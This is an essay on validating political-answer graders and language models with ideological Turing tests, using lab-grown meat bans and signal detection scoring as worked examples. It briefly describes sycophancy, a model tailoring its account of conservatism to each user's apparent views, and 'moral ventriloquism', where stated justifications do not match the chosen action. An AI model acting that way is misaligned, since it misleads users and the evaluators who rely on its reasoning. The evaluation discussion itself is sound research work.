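# Ideological Turing tests for validating graders and language models on political traditions

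## The ideological Turing test and its two uses in validation

In an ideological Turing test, a participant argues as an adherent of a view they do not hold, and people who do hold it judge the performance. A libertarian might answer questions as a liberal would, while liberals try to tell the libertarian's answers from those of real liberals. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011, partly as a wager, to find out which side of American politics understands the other better. At the University of Sheffield, Brand, Brady and Stafford turned it into a measure of open-mindedness in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025). The AI company Anthropic names it in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) as a standard for how its model Claude should describe political views. The test might also be used to certify the people and programs that grade political answers, and to check whether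 a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represents a political tradition faithfully. A political tradition here means a body of thought with texts, theorists and living adherents, such as conservatism or libertarianism, rather than a party or one user's opinions.

The ideological Turing test is named after a test that Turing (1950) based on a party game. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question of whether machines can think with this game, because Turing did not want the answer to depend on how people commonly use the words. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them questions, reads their typewritten answers and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator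 would decide wrongly as often as before. The first version therefore already had one sort of person passing for another, and it already measured success by comparison, because the machine has to do as well as the man did. Unlike in later versions, the judge need not belong to the group being imitated, since Turing's interrogator could be of either sex.

### Caplan's proposal

Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, the economist and newspaper columnist. Roell, in *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, had asked Krugman whether liberals feel so sure of being right that they can ignore conservative arguments. Krugman replied that a liberal, or a "saltwater" economist (one from the broadly Keynesian departments near the American coasts), can give a coherent account of what the other side thinks because liberals listen, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. He said that if you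 ask a conservative what liberals want, the answer is that they want everybody on trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. Krugman said he was speaking from his own experience, but Caplan's quotation began just after that qualification, as one of his readers complained, which made the claim look more sweeping than it was.

Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib that the remark was self-congratulatory, but he took the idea behind it seriously because it could be measured. He proposed joining a chat room with five random liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers questioning and voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He set no pass mark because the bet depended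 only on which of them did better.

Caplan based his confidence on schooling. Economics students at Princeton in the 1990s, including him, had to learn Keynesian macroeconomics whether or not they agreed with it, but could graduate without learning how conservatism differs from libertarianism. He therefore wanted to compare people within the same field, since it would mean little if the novelist Ayn Rand could not explain Keynes.

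Caplan described the ability the test measures as being able “to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents” and called it a symptom of objectivity and wisdom. He also argued that a position is less likely to be right if someone can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement, as he thought happens with free trade. Validating a grader requires only the narrower inference that someone who can pass for a conservative knows what conservatives think.

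Even that inference is looser than it looks, because Caplan's definition concerns stating a view, while his chat room tests whether people take you for a member. Within a week, in a follow-up on Econlib (2011), he listed the questions most likely to expose him, and hardly any were about doctrine. He did not follow the news, was bad at faking political moods, and did not know the current vocabulary of a subculture; a liberal of the 1930s might be easier to imitate than a living one. Even a direct request for arguments could expose him, because he would get carried away and spell out what real liberals take for granted. A reader objected that the test was supposed to be about articulating opponents' beliefs, not sharing their feelings and interests. Anyone who organises such a test has to decide whether to test the ability to state a view or the ability to pass as a member, and write the questions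 accordingly.

In the chat room example, Caplan is the imitator, the person or model that argues as an adherent without being one. The five liberals are genuine adherents, people who hold the view, and the voters compare his statements with theirs. Each voter is a judge, and the judges whose verdicts the organisers pool make up the panel. Graders have no role in the chat room. They are people or programs that score answers to political questions elsewhere, often in bulk, and the idea is that some of them should have to take the test first.

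Caplan wanted adherents as judges, and two comments under his Econlib post support that choice. One reader suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool fellow liberals much more easily than conservatives. The economist David Friedman recalled the opposite error. As a Harvard undergraduate in 1964, he defended Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate, to a friendly stranger. The stranger had clearly never heard the arguments and finally asked whether Friedman was joking. Outsiders can therefore misjudge both impostors and sincere adherents. Experiments are needed to show whether insiders do much better, and which insiders do.

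### Steelmanning, Dennett's rule and sounding human

Steelmanning means building the strongest version of a view one disagrees with. *In favor of steelmanning*, a 2023 defence of the practice, holds that the person doing it decides which version is strongest. If adherents dislike the result, that may be a sign that the builder has more to learn from them, but it does not make the exercise a failure. Because steelmanning does not require adherents' approval, Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, distinguishes it from passing an ideological Turing test. He quotes the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, who found that steel-man versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Bensinger prefers the ideological Turing test, in a version that requires reproducing the substance of a view but not its adherents' jargon or speech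 patterns.

Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replied that Bensinger had it backwards. Davis argued that the test measures how well you understand someone else's view of the world, but that we usually want to learn about the world itself, and repairing a flawed argument helps more with that than reproducing it. This may well be right for someone looking for the truth about a policy. But a person grading accounts of conservatism wants to know what conservatives think, so an improved version of conservatism is a wrong answer.

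The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended something closer to the test. In *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, he wrote that a critic should first try to restate a position so clearly that its holder thanks the critic and wishes they had put it that way themselves. He credited the rule to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. As in the ideological Turing test, adherents judge the result. But the holder knows that the restatement comes from a critic, answers only for their own position, and has no statement by a fellow adherent to compare it with. Dennett's ideal restatement might also stand out among adherents' own statements, because it improves on what they usually say.

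Some versions of the test are closer to Dennett than to Turing, though. Brand and colleagues had people write arguments for the side they opposed, then asked members of that side how strongly they agreed. Under this agreement criterion, an imitator passes if adherents agree with the imitated arguments as much as with arguments from their own side. The deception criterion comes from the chat-room version of the test, and an imitator meets it if judges call imitations genuine about as often as they call real statements genuine.

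When a language model is the imitator, judges may also confuse sounding human with representing conservative views accurately. They may call a text fake only because they sense that a machine wrote it, even though every conservative among them would endorse its content. They may also accept a text that sounds human, typing errors included, but attributes to conservatives a view that none of them hold. Turing's original test was about whether a machine could pass as human. An experimenter who wants to test how well a model represents political views has to keep style from deciding the result, for instance by rewriting all the statements in the same plain prose.

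### Grading without an answer key

A language model is a program that developers train on a large body of text to predict how a text continues, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user asks what a conservative would think of some new law, the model composes a new reply that nobody has checked. Developers and researchers therefore grade samples of these replies, using a grader that scores each one against written criteria. Anthropic, for example, used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of human raters to score how evenly several models handled requests from opposing political sides. Fidelity is how closely an account of a tradition matches what the tradition holds, including what it implies in new cases. Grading fidelity differs from grading evenness because the grader must know the tradition.

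Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, makes validation harder. Suppose one user mentions the family ranch before asking for the conservative view of lab-grown meat, and another mentions a subscription to a free-market magazine. A sycophantic model gives each of them the version of conservatism they would like. Both are satisfied, but the answers reflect their own views more than the tradition. Approval from adherents is therefore weak evidence of fidelity if the model could tell what views they held.

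A grader can check arithmetic against an answer key, but there is no agreed key for what a political philosophy implies about a particular bill. Even for political bias, a related and much more studied problem, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and no consensus on how to measure it.

Suppose the task is to answer, as an American conservative would, whether a state should ban the sale of meat grown from animal cells in a lab. The classics of conservatism don't directly address this question, since American regulators first authorised the sale of such a product in 2023. Florida and Alabama enacted the first bans in 2024, and eight states had one by late November 2026, according to Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*.

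Governor Ron DeSantis presented Florida's ban on lab-grown meat as resistance to a "global elite" that wanted to force petri-dish meat and bugs on the world, according to Scientific American's *Florida's Beef with Lab-Grown Meat Is Evidence-Free*. Reason's *Ron DeSantis Says Letting People Buy Cultivated Meat Is Like Forcing Them To Eat Bugs* quotes a cattleman in the state legislature as saying, "Real meat is made by God Himself." This traditionalist case appeals to a given order and a way of life, and it lets the state defend them. Market-minded conservatives start from the buyer and seller. In The Daily Economy's *Florida's Faux-Meat Ban Slaughtered Free Enterprise*, Paul Mueller accepted that government should prevent fraud and misleading labels, but complained that Florida had gone far beyond this at the urging of the ranchers' lobby.

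In South Dakota, Republicans disagreed with each other. Julie Auch, a Republican legislator worried about a "takeover" of the state's livestock industry, sponsored a bill to class lab-grown meat as adulterated food. Western Livestock Journal's *SD governor vetoes bill that would ban lab-grown meat* reported that it passed the House 45 to 22 and the Senate 18 to 16. The Republican governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed it in February 2026. He said he would not eat the products himself, but “it is against our values to ban products just because we don’t like them.” He plainly regards those values as conservative, since in June he issued ten policy commitments under that label, which the political blog South Dakota War College published as *Governor Rhoden Makes Conservative Policy Commitments* (2026). The House then split 32 to 32 on the veto, well short of the two-thirds needed to override it (Rifaat,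 2026). But Rhoden also signed a compromise, a five-year moratorium, so his answer depends on how long the ban would last.

Some ranchers and religious conservatives oppose the ban, as economists do, so the two positions do not quite belong to two kinds of people. The South Dakota Cattlemen's Association called the bill "government overreach" in a statement that American Ag Network published as *SD Cattlemen's Association Respond to HB 1077*, and the state's Farm Bureau also backed the veto, according to DRG News (2026). *DeSantis Wrong to Criminalize Lab-Grown Meat* (2024), which first ran in the conservative magazine National Review, came from the Discovery Institute, a think tank better known for opposing Darwinism than for defending markets. Reason quotes a Democratic legislator in Florida, Anna Eskamani, praising "the free market" and "competition." A panel of market-minded conservatives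 who read her speech without her name might well think she was one of them.

Suppose two graders mark answers about what conservatism implies for a ban on lab-grown meat. One applies the rule that conservatives distrust government bans, and marks the pro-ban answer wrong. The other follows the votes of Republican legislators, and marks the anti-ban answer wrong. Each can apply its rule with perfect consistency across thousands of answers, even though neither rule adequately describes the tradition. The ideological Turing test is an attempt to work around the lack of an answer key. Perhaps nobody can write down what conservatism implies for lab-grown meat, but conservatives may still recognise their own side's reasoning when they read it, and notice when an outsider gets it wrong.

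### Certifying a grader, checking a model

To certify a grader, the organisers have it take the test itself. Before a person or program scores any answers about conservatism, it writes as a conservative on a range of questions, including the meat ban, and a panel of conservatives judges its statements alongside those of genuine adherents. Passing gives some reason to trust the grader's later scores. This approach is practical because a panel can examine one grader but cannot read every answer that a model gives. However, it requires an additional inference, because the panel has only seen the grader write, and someone might write convincingly as a conservative but be bad at judging what others have written.

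Validating a language model takes one step fewer than validating a grader, because the panel directly judges the answers that the model writes as an adherent of the tradition. The verdict applies only to the topics and instructions that the organisers tested.

The split over the ban complicates both uses. A candidate grader that defends the ban by appeal to ranching and the created order could fail before a panel of market-minded conservatives and pass before traditionalists. If a one-sided panel certifies a one-sided grader, that grader will apply one wing's conservatism to every answer it scores. When a model is tested, the most faithful short answer is probably that conservatives disagree, with the reasons on each side. But that answer would tend to reveal that the model is not an adherent, since an adherent with a view on the ban usually argues for that view. To pass, the model has to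 pick a wing, and a model that always picked the same one could pass repeatedly before a sympathetic panel while leaving the other wing out.

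## Does passing show understanding?

Anyone who uses the test to certify a grader or to check a language model relies on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. An imitator who passes produces what genuine adherents produce.
2. Producing that requires understanding the view.
3. Someone who understands the view can apply it to cases that the tradition has not settled.
4. Someone who understands the view can grade answers about it fairly.

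Checking a model does not require the premise about grading. All four premises are plausible when the imitator is a person, and schools rely on similar ones when they let people who once passed an exam grade it. But each premise has exceptions, which matter more when the imitator is a language model.

### Vocabulary and reasoning

Passing shows that a statement resembled adherents' statements in the features the judges noticed, which may have been its reasoning or only its vocabulary. For example, an imitator might write that the family ranch is one of the "little platoons" on which "ordered liberty" depends, and that Florida was right to defend it by banning lab-grown meat. Conservatives have long favoured both phrases, and many would judge the statement genuine. But it doesn't explain why defending ranches justifies banning a product, and the imitator may not have an explanation.

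Judges can ask for reasons in a live test, and organisers can include "why" questions in a written one. This helps less than one would hope, because genuine adherents often leave their reasons out. Caplan expected to give himself away by spelling out what real liberals take for granted. If adherents mostly offer slogans, an imitator can match them by repeating those slogans with very little understanding. The questions therefore have to draw arguments out of the adherents as well.

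Judges also differ in how easily they are fooled. The philosopher Ned Block raised this problem with Turing's original test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His example was Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it gave one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room because she wanted to talk to it privately. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are. He also worried that judges might reject an intelligent machine merely because its style struck them as mechanical.

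Language models are especially good at getting the register right. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models answered moral dilemmas overwhelmingly in the language of the highest stages of moral development, close to the reverse of the pattern among people. Neither model size nor prompt wording made much difference. In some models, the stated justification did not fit the chosen action. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism" and suspect that training causes it, although their evidence is only correlational. A model imitating a conservative could similarly talk about prudence and tradition in every answer and still recommend whatever it would have recommended anyway.

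### Memorised answers and Block's machine

In 2014 the economist Noah Smith argued that the ideological Turing test should be abandoned, mainly because an ideology, unlike intelligence, has a limited set of questions and answers that anyone can learn by heart. His example was Austrian economics, a free-market school that starts from the axiom that humans act. If asked why one must accept the axiom, Smith could reply that denying it is itself an action, so the denial refutes itself. He had copied this answer from the website of the Mises Institute, a centre of the school, and said it made no sense to him. He thought that with a little rewording he had a decent chance of beating a sincere believer who had studied the website less carefully.

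Another of Smith's examples was Alan Sokal, the physicist who got a nonsensical article into a journal of cultural studies. The example is weaker than it looks because Sokal passed as a friendly outsider, not as a scholar in the field. As Smith's readers pointed out, the editors later said that the article had interested them because a physicist wrote it, and that they would have rejected it from a humanities scholar. Smith also objected to how people use the test in arguments. He wrote that telling an opponent "you couldn't pass an ideological Turing test" is usually a way of demanding that they adopt your terminology and premises. He may well be right, but that is not an objection to actually running the test.

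Defenders of the test have a decent answer to the objection that people could pass by memorising. One reader pointed out that students can pass nearly any examination that way, and another said that mathematics professors deal with this by adding a question too unlike the practice problems for memory to help. The same method would work on Smith. A questioner could ask him whether a sleeping man refutes the axiom. According to one reader, Austrians reply that they only ever meant purposeful action, but the paragraph Smith had copied does not say so. New questions also keep arising for political traditions, as lab-grown meat did for conservatism, so the list of answers to memorise is never complete.

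Smith also raised a harder question about someone who passes and then says they understood none of it. Either passing is what we mean by understanding, and this person is wrong about not having understood, or people can pass without understanding.

Block had imagined a machine that raises the same choice about intelligence. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions make sense. The list is finite because English has finitely many words and people can type only so many in an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, the machine looks up the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The programmers could model the replies on a particular person, such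 as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block wrote that it would have "the intelligence of a toaster." All the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block knew that no one could build his lookup table. He put the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences, quite arbitrarily, at 10¹⁵. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That answer is of little use against an ideological Turing test, because its defenders need only claim that a pass is good evidence of understanding. A machine that can't be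 built doesn't weaken that evidence. The practical danger is a much smaller table. If judges always ask the same twenty questions about conservatism, a machine could pass the test by repeating twenty good answers written by real conservatives.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replied to Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This view is more hopeful for organisers than Block's, since a panel sees only behaviour.

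Organisers should care about understanding because a panel can try only a few questions, and understanding is what would make the other answers trustworthy. A table that held a conservative's answer to every possible question would represent conservatism rather well without understanding it, but a panel could not check every answer. Haas and colleagues made a similar argument about moral competence in *Nature* in 2026. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they said proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale.

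A language model falls between Aunt Bertha's table and a well-read person. It composes its replies, but its developers trained it on a great deal of text, including text by adherents. A recent model's training data probably includes the columns for and against Florida's ban that a panel would have in mind. Block's principle allows for degrees, so a performance is weaker evidence of the performer's own intelligence the more it echoes someone else's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

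Models may still do more than echo. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) collects evidence from researchers who look inside models, and that evidence is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, used the same 28 neurons to answer ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" It had learned a general method for adding. GPT-2 had learned to sort film reviews reliably into favourable and unfavourable ones, but its verdicts depended partly on the actors' names. When the researchers swapped a name for one that usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind, the verdict often flipped. A model's imitation of a conservative could rest on a similar cue, such as the rule that a conservative opposes any proposal containing the word "ban". A panel that reads only fluent answers cannot detect this, but it has a better chance if the organisers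 reword the question so that the usual cue is missing or points the wrong way.

### Applying principles to lab-grown meat

A person can recite a tradition's principles without knowing how much each one weighs or what it gives way to. Someone may have learned, correctly, that American conservatives believe in limited government, free enterprise and respect for inherited ways of life. Paul Mueller attacked Florida's ban on lab-grown meat but accepted rules against misleading labels. Reasoning from the principles alone, this person might expect a market-minded conservative to oppose the ban and any rule about labels, since both are government interference. The same person, hearing that Governor Rhoden vetoed South Dakota's ban, might predict that he would also reject the moratorium, which he signed.

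A model can still make mistakes about a case the tradition has not settled. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers test the moral reasoning of language models, helps explain how by separating two tasks. One is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a question q. The other is to produce a judgment j on q with a justification r that validly derives j from the principles of a theory T and the relevant features of the case. A model can do either without the other. It might predict to the percentage point how many conservatives favour a meat ban but be unable to explain why they do. Or it might correctly derive the free-market case against the ban but fail to predict that South Dakota's legislature would pass one.

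Representing a tradition faithfully in new cases requires deriving positions from it as well as predicting what its adherents would say. These derivations are hard to assess for conservatism. Utilitarianism at least has a principle to start from, but even for moral theories of that kind, Kierans and colleagues find no shared record of what counts as applying them correctly. For conservatism, adherents have to judge whether a derivation is good, and they disagree.

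People who can explain a principle well can usually apply it too. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question reveals the mistake. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer without error only if they interpret the concept correctly. Examinations work for people because they contain keystones. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

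The same applies to a panel of conservatives, who naturally ask the questions that liberals tend to get wrong. A model may instead fail on a point that liberals would all get right and no conservative would think to raise.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of it. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were shown, compared with the half expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then ended the third line of a poem with "soft" to rhyme with "out", even though it said the two words don't rhyme when asked.

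Those models are old, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested models with stories about what characters know and believe. On one set of questions, a Llama model recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% right when it had to use them to predict or judge behaviour. On another set, no model showed a gap of more than 8.5 percentage points, and changing how the models were run closed part of the gap. When RIET Lab had twelve leading models apply moral principles to cases, the models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that the answer format and task framing accounted for much of this. None of these experiments involved a political tradition, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model which explains conservatism well will apply it well, or to assume the reverse.

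Cases where a tradition's principles and its stereotype lead to different answers are good material for a test, because language models do better when the right answer is a likely one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence, and in 13% when it was an unlikely one. Later reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them. In politics, the South Dakota Cattlemen's Association opposed banning ranchers' new competitor, for conservative reasons, although a model relying on likelihood would probably say that ranchers wanted the ban.

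### Three claims a pass might support

Someone who reports that an imitator passed could be making any of three separate claims: that it sounds like an adherent, that it knows adherents' reasons, or that it reaches the conclusions the tradition supports. An imitator that complains about petri-dish meat and the global elite sounds like a certain kind of Florida Republican. To show that it knows the reasons, it would have to explain why the law should protect a way of life from a product that nobody has to buy, and how a free-market conservative would reply. To test whether it reaches the conclusions the tradition supports, the panel would need a case that no columnist has written about yet, and would have to examine how the imitator reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

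Passing under the deception criterion mainly shows that the test-taker can sound like an adherent of the tradition. Under the agreement criterion, judges respond to the argument itself, so passing is better evidence of a grasp of the reasons, although people also agree with slogans. Sounding like an adherent matters least for both grading and explaining. A grader of answers about conservatism could sound nothing like a conservative and still be excellent, as long as it could identify the reasons behind conservative positions and work out what follows from them. The same is true of a model that explains conservatism to a student.

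### Understanding without fairness

A person can understand a view well and still be a bad grader of answers about it. Parodists and opposition researchers have to know their targets well, and by Caplan's reasoning, someone who imitates a view successfully and still rejects it has more reason to think it false. Such a grader might mark down a faithful answer because they think its argument is bad. A grader may also be careless, and someone who spends a day polishing ten statements for a panel may spend ten seconds on each of the five thousand answers that follow. Boredom is not a problem for programs, but the models that defined concepts correctly and then misclassified examples had trouble with the kind of task a grader performs.

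People can disagree with a view without being hostile to it. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib mentioned Ken MacLeod, a Scottish novelist who says he is a Trotskyist and votes Labour. The libertarians in his fiction argue so convincingly that the Libertarian Futurist Society chose two of the novels for its annual Prometheus Award.

In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), the philosopher Michael Hannon gave reasons to think that understanding and fairness tend to go together. Many theorists value political debate because they expect it to lead citizens towards the truth. Hannon reviewed evidence that it often polarises them instead, and proposed that debate should aim at empathetic understanding, which German philosophers call *Verstehen*. To understand in this sense why Harris voted for Trump, one has to re-enact Harris's thinking until the vote seems sensible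 from Harris's position, though one need not agree with it.

Hannon proposed using Caplan's idea, which he called the "political Turing test", to find out whether someone has managed this. A Democrat who says that Republicans voted for Trump because they are stupid would fail. Hannon called the test a useful heuristic and "not a perfect criterion". He would also let a neutral person judge it, which is risky, given how badly a stranger misread the young David Friedman's sincere defence of Goldwater.

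Hannon expected people who understand their opponents to feel less contempt for them, and contempt is the worry with a hostile grader. In an experiment he cites, by Grönlund and colleagues, citizens discussed immigration for about four hours and their empathy for outsiders grew. But trained moderators led the discussions under written rules about respect, and nobody had to pass as someone else. The result is encouraging about moderated conversation, but it is little evidence about people who have learned to imitate their opponents, possibly in order to beat them. Organisers would do better to check a candidate's grading directly than to infer its quality from a good imitation.

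### Complete and honest tests

*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, an online post, would build fairness into the test by adding four conditions to fooling the observers. The imitator must avoid rhetorical tricks, such as leaving out relevant information, and must not make the other side look irrational. They must also keep up the imitation through very long debates with experts who question them closely, and be able to answer every argument they would use for their real position.

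The post's main claim is that nobody can pass such a test while holding a decisive argument against the view. If you had one, the experts could put it to you, and you would have no reasonable reply as an adherent. You may still disagree with the view because you start from different assumptions, but you cannot have a decisive argument for those assumptions either, or the experts would put that to you instead.

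A reader objected that this conflates understanding a view with finding it defensible. Some adherents would give up their position if they knew what the imitator knows, and others have no good answer to a particular argument. For example, someone might support the meat ban only because they believe American regulators never authorised any lab-grown meat. An imitator who knows about the 2023 authorisation understands this person perfectly. But when an expert brings up the authorisation, the imitator must either dodge the point, which breaks the rule against omissions, or deny it, which looks irrational.

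The long questioning by experts and the rule against omissions are worth borrowing for certifying graders, because they make memorised answers much less useful. The requirement that the view look rational is not worth borrowing, because it would exclude graders who know exactly where a tradition is weak, and a faithful account includes those weaknesses. Smith asked what it means to understand an ideology that contradicts itself, and presumably that includes being able to reproduce the contradiction.

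### What a failed test shows

Failure is also hard to interpret, because the imitator may know the tradition better than the panel. Friedrich Hayek, whom many libertarians revere, wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a wealthy society could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing. An imitator who defended such a guarantee on Hayek's grounds before a panel of libertarians might well lose to a genuine adherent who had never read Hayek. Hannon concedes that people do not always know why they hold their views. An imitator who has correctly worked out an adherent's real motive may therefore sound wrong to an adherent who has a nobler explanation.

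Some views are also harder to fake than others. One of Smith's readers said that a believer in UFOs could easily pass as a sceptic by saying there has never been any good evidence. A sceptic posing as a believer has to know a lot of arbitrary lore. So if conservatives and liberals pass as each other at different rates, the reason might be the views themselves rather than how well each side understands the other.

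A language model's failure may not show that it lacks the ability. Queloz and Beckmann describe models that got almost every parenthesis-balancing problem wrong because unreliable mechanisms drowned out a reliable one. When researchers amplified the reliable mechanism, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A model that writes feeble conservative arguments may likewise do much better with different instructions or more room to reason, so one attempt isn't enough to conclude that it can't.

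Organisers can check whether the panel is at fault by including a few passages by the tradition's own theorists, unsigned and in modern prose, among the other statements. If libertarian judges also reject a passage by Hayek, their rejection of an imitator who argued like him does not show that the imitator misunderstood libertarianism.

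## How a pass is scored

Suppose an imitator writes, "God gave us cattle, and I'm glad Florida told the billionaires to keep their petri dishes." A panel of market-minded conservatives reads this among statements by real conservatives. They have all met people who talk this way, so 60% of them call it genuine, about the same share as for the real statements. But when the panelists rate their agreement from 1 to 7, the imitation averages 3 and the real statements average 5.5. The imitation meets the deception criterion but fails the agreement criterion. Conversely, the panel might agree with a statement that government should punish fraud and otherwise leave shoppers alone, but call it fake because it reads like a civics textbook.

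Genuine adherents' statements don't get full marks either. In a 1972 experiment that Econlib describes, hawks rejected as too extreme 11 of 40 statements that other hawks had written. Both criteria therefore need as a baseline the score that the same panel gives genuine adherents' statements.

Brand and colleagues scored agreement with and without a baseline. An argument passed their absolute version if an adherent marked "agree" or "strongly agree". It passed their relative version if the mark was at least as high as adherents' average for their own side's arguments, rounded to the nearest point. Non-vegans gave their own side's arguments an average of 4.49 out of 7, which rounds down to "neither agree nor disagree". When vegans argued as non-vegans, 32% of their arguments passed the absolute version and 71% passed the relative one. The relative version is fairer to the vegans because it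 compares their arguments with those of actual non-vegans, but an argument could pass it even if the reader neither agreed nor disagreed.

### Formats and chance rates

Judges who learn nothing from the statements will still be right some of the time, and how often depends on the format.

| Format | What the judge does | What guessing produces |
|---|---|---|
| Single statements | Marks each one real or fake | 50% correct, if half are real |
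| Choice between two | Says which of the two is the adherent | 50% correct |
| One impostor among six | Votes for the impostor | 1 in 6 correct, about 17% |
| Confidence scale | Rates how likely each statement is to be genuine | The real statement gets the higher rating in half of all pairs, ignoring ties |
| Agreement scale | Rates how far they agree | No chance rate, only the baseline |

A judge who sees one statement at a time can call every statement genuine. Pairing a genuine statement with an imitation prevents this, because the judge must pick one as the imitation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, add that judges must not be biased towards the first or second statement, so organisers should shuffle the order.

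In the chat room that Caplan proposed, he would have fooled the liberals completely if he received about 17% of the votes for who the impostor was, the share expected from random guessing. But the result also depends on the other participants. One eccentric liberal could draw most of the votes and make Caplan look like a brilliant imitator, so a single room isn't enough.

### Sensitivity and bias

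Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates how well judges discriminate from how trusting they are. In this theory, every statement gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of being genuine, and the judge says "genuine" when the impression exceeds some personal threshold. The impressions from real statements form one bell curve and those from imitations form another. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

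d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of real statements that judges call genuine, and F is the share of imitations that they call genuine. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If judges can't tell the statements apart, H equals F and d′ is zero. Response bias, c, measures how far the threshold lies from the neutral point midway between the peaks:

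c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose judges call 70% of real statements and 62% of imitations genuine. Then z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is 0.305, which gives d′ ≈ 0.22 and c ≈ −0.41. The judges can barely tell real statements from imitations, and they lean towards answering "genuine". If half the statements are real, they judge 54% of them correctly. By the same theory, they would pick the real adherent from a pair about 56% of the time, and the impostor from a group of six about 22% of the time.

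A more suspicious panel might call only 38% of real statements and 30% of imitations genuine. Its d′ is also 0.22, but its c is +0.41. The same imitator would fool 62% of the first panel but only 30% of the second, although the second is no better at telling imitations from real statements. A report that someone "fooled 62% of conservatives" therefore means little without the percentage of real conservatives' statements that the same judges called genuine.

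The percentage of correct answers can also mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test who have to say which faces they have seen before. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and so gets 84% right overall. The other says "old" more readily, to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2, so the second person's memory may be just as good.

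The sign convention for c differs between studies, so readers need to know which one a study uses before comparing results. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign. A positive value then means that judges lean towards "genuine". Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, an account of an American experiment, uses this reversed sign. The encyclopedia uses one convention in its text and the other in its formula.

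A judge who calls all eight real statements genuine has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of "genuine" verdicts and 1 to the number of statements, which turns 8 out of 8 into 8.5 out of 9, or 0.94.

The other problem is that d′ is independent of bias only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide. Imitations might well vary more than real statements, since some imitators are very poor. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* reports simulations in which two conditions with equal sensitivity but different bias could falsely appear to differ in d′, and more trials made this error more likely. Anyone who compares a trusting panel with a suspicious one should therefore collect confidence ratings to estimate the widths of the curves.

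### Showing that there is no difference

Under the deception criterion, declaring a pass whenever an ordinary significance test finds no difference between imitations and real statements would let an organiser certify a bad grader by keeping the panel small. Suppose the rates of 70% and 62% come from 100 judgements of real statements and 100 of imitations. The 8-point gap isn't statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to 21 points. But that interval also includes gaps far too large for a pass. With 1,000 judgements of each kind and the same rates, the interval runs from 4 to 12 points and the imitator fails.

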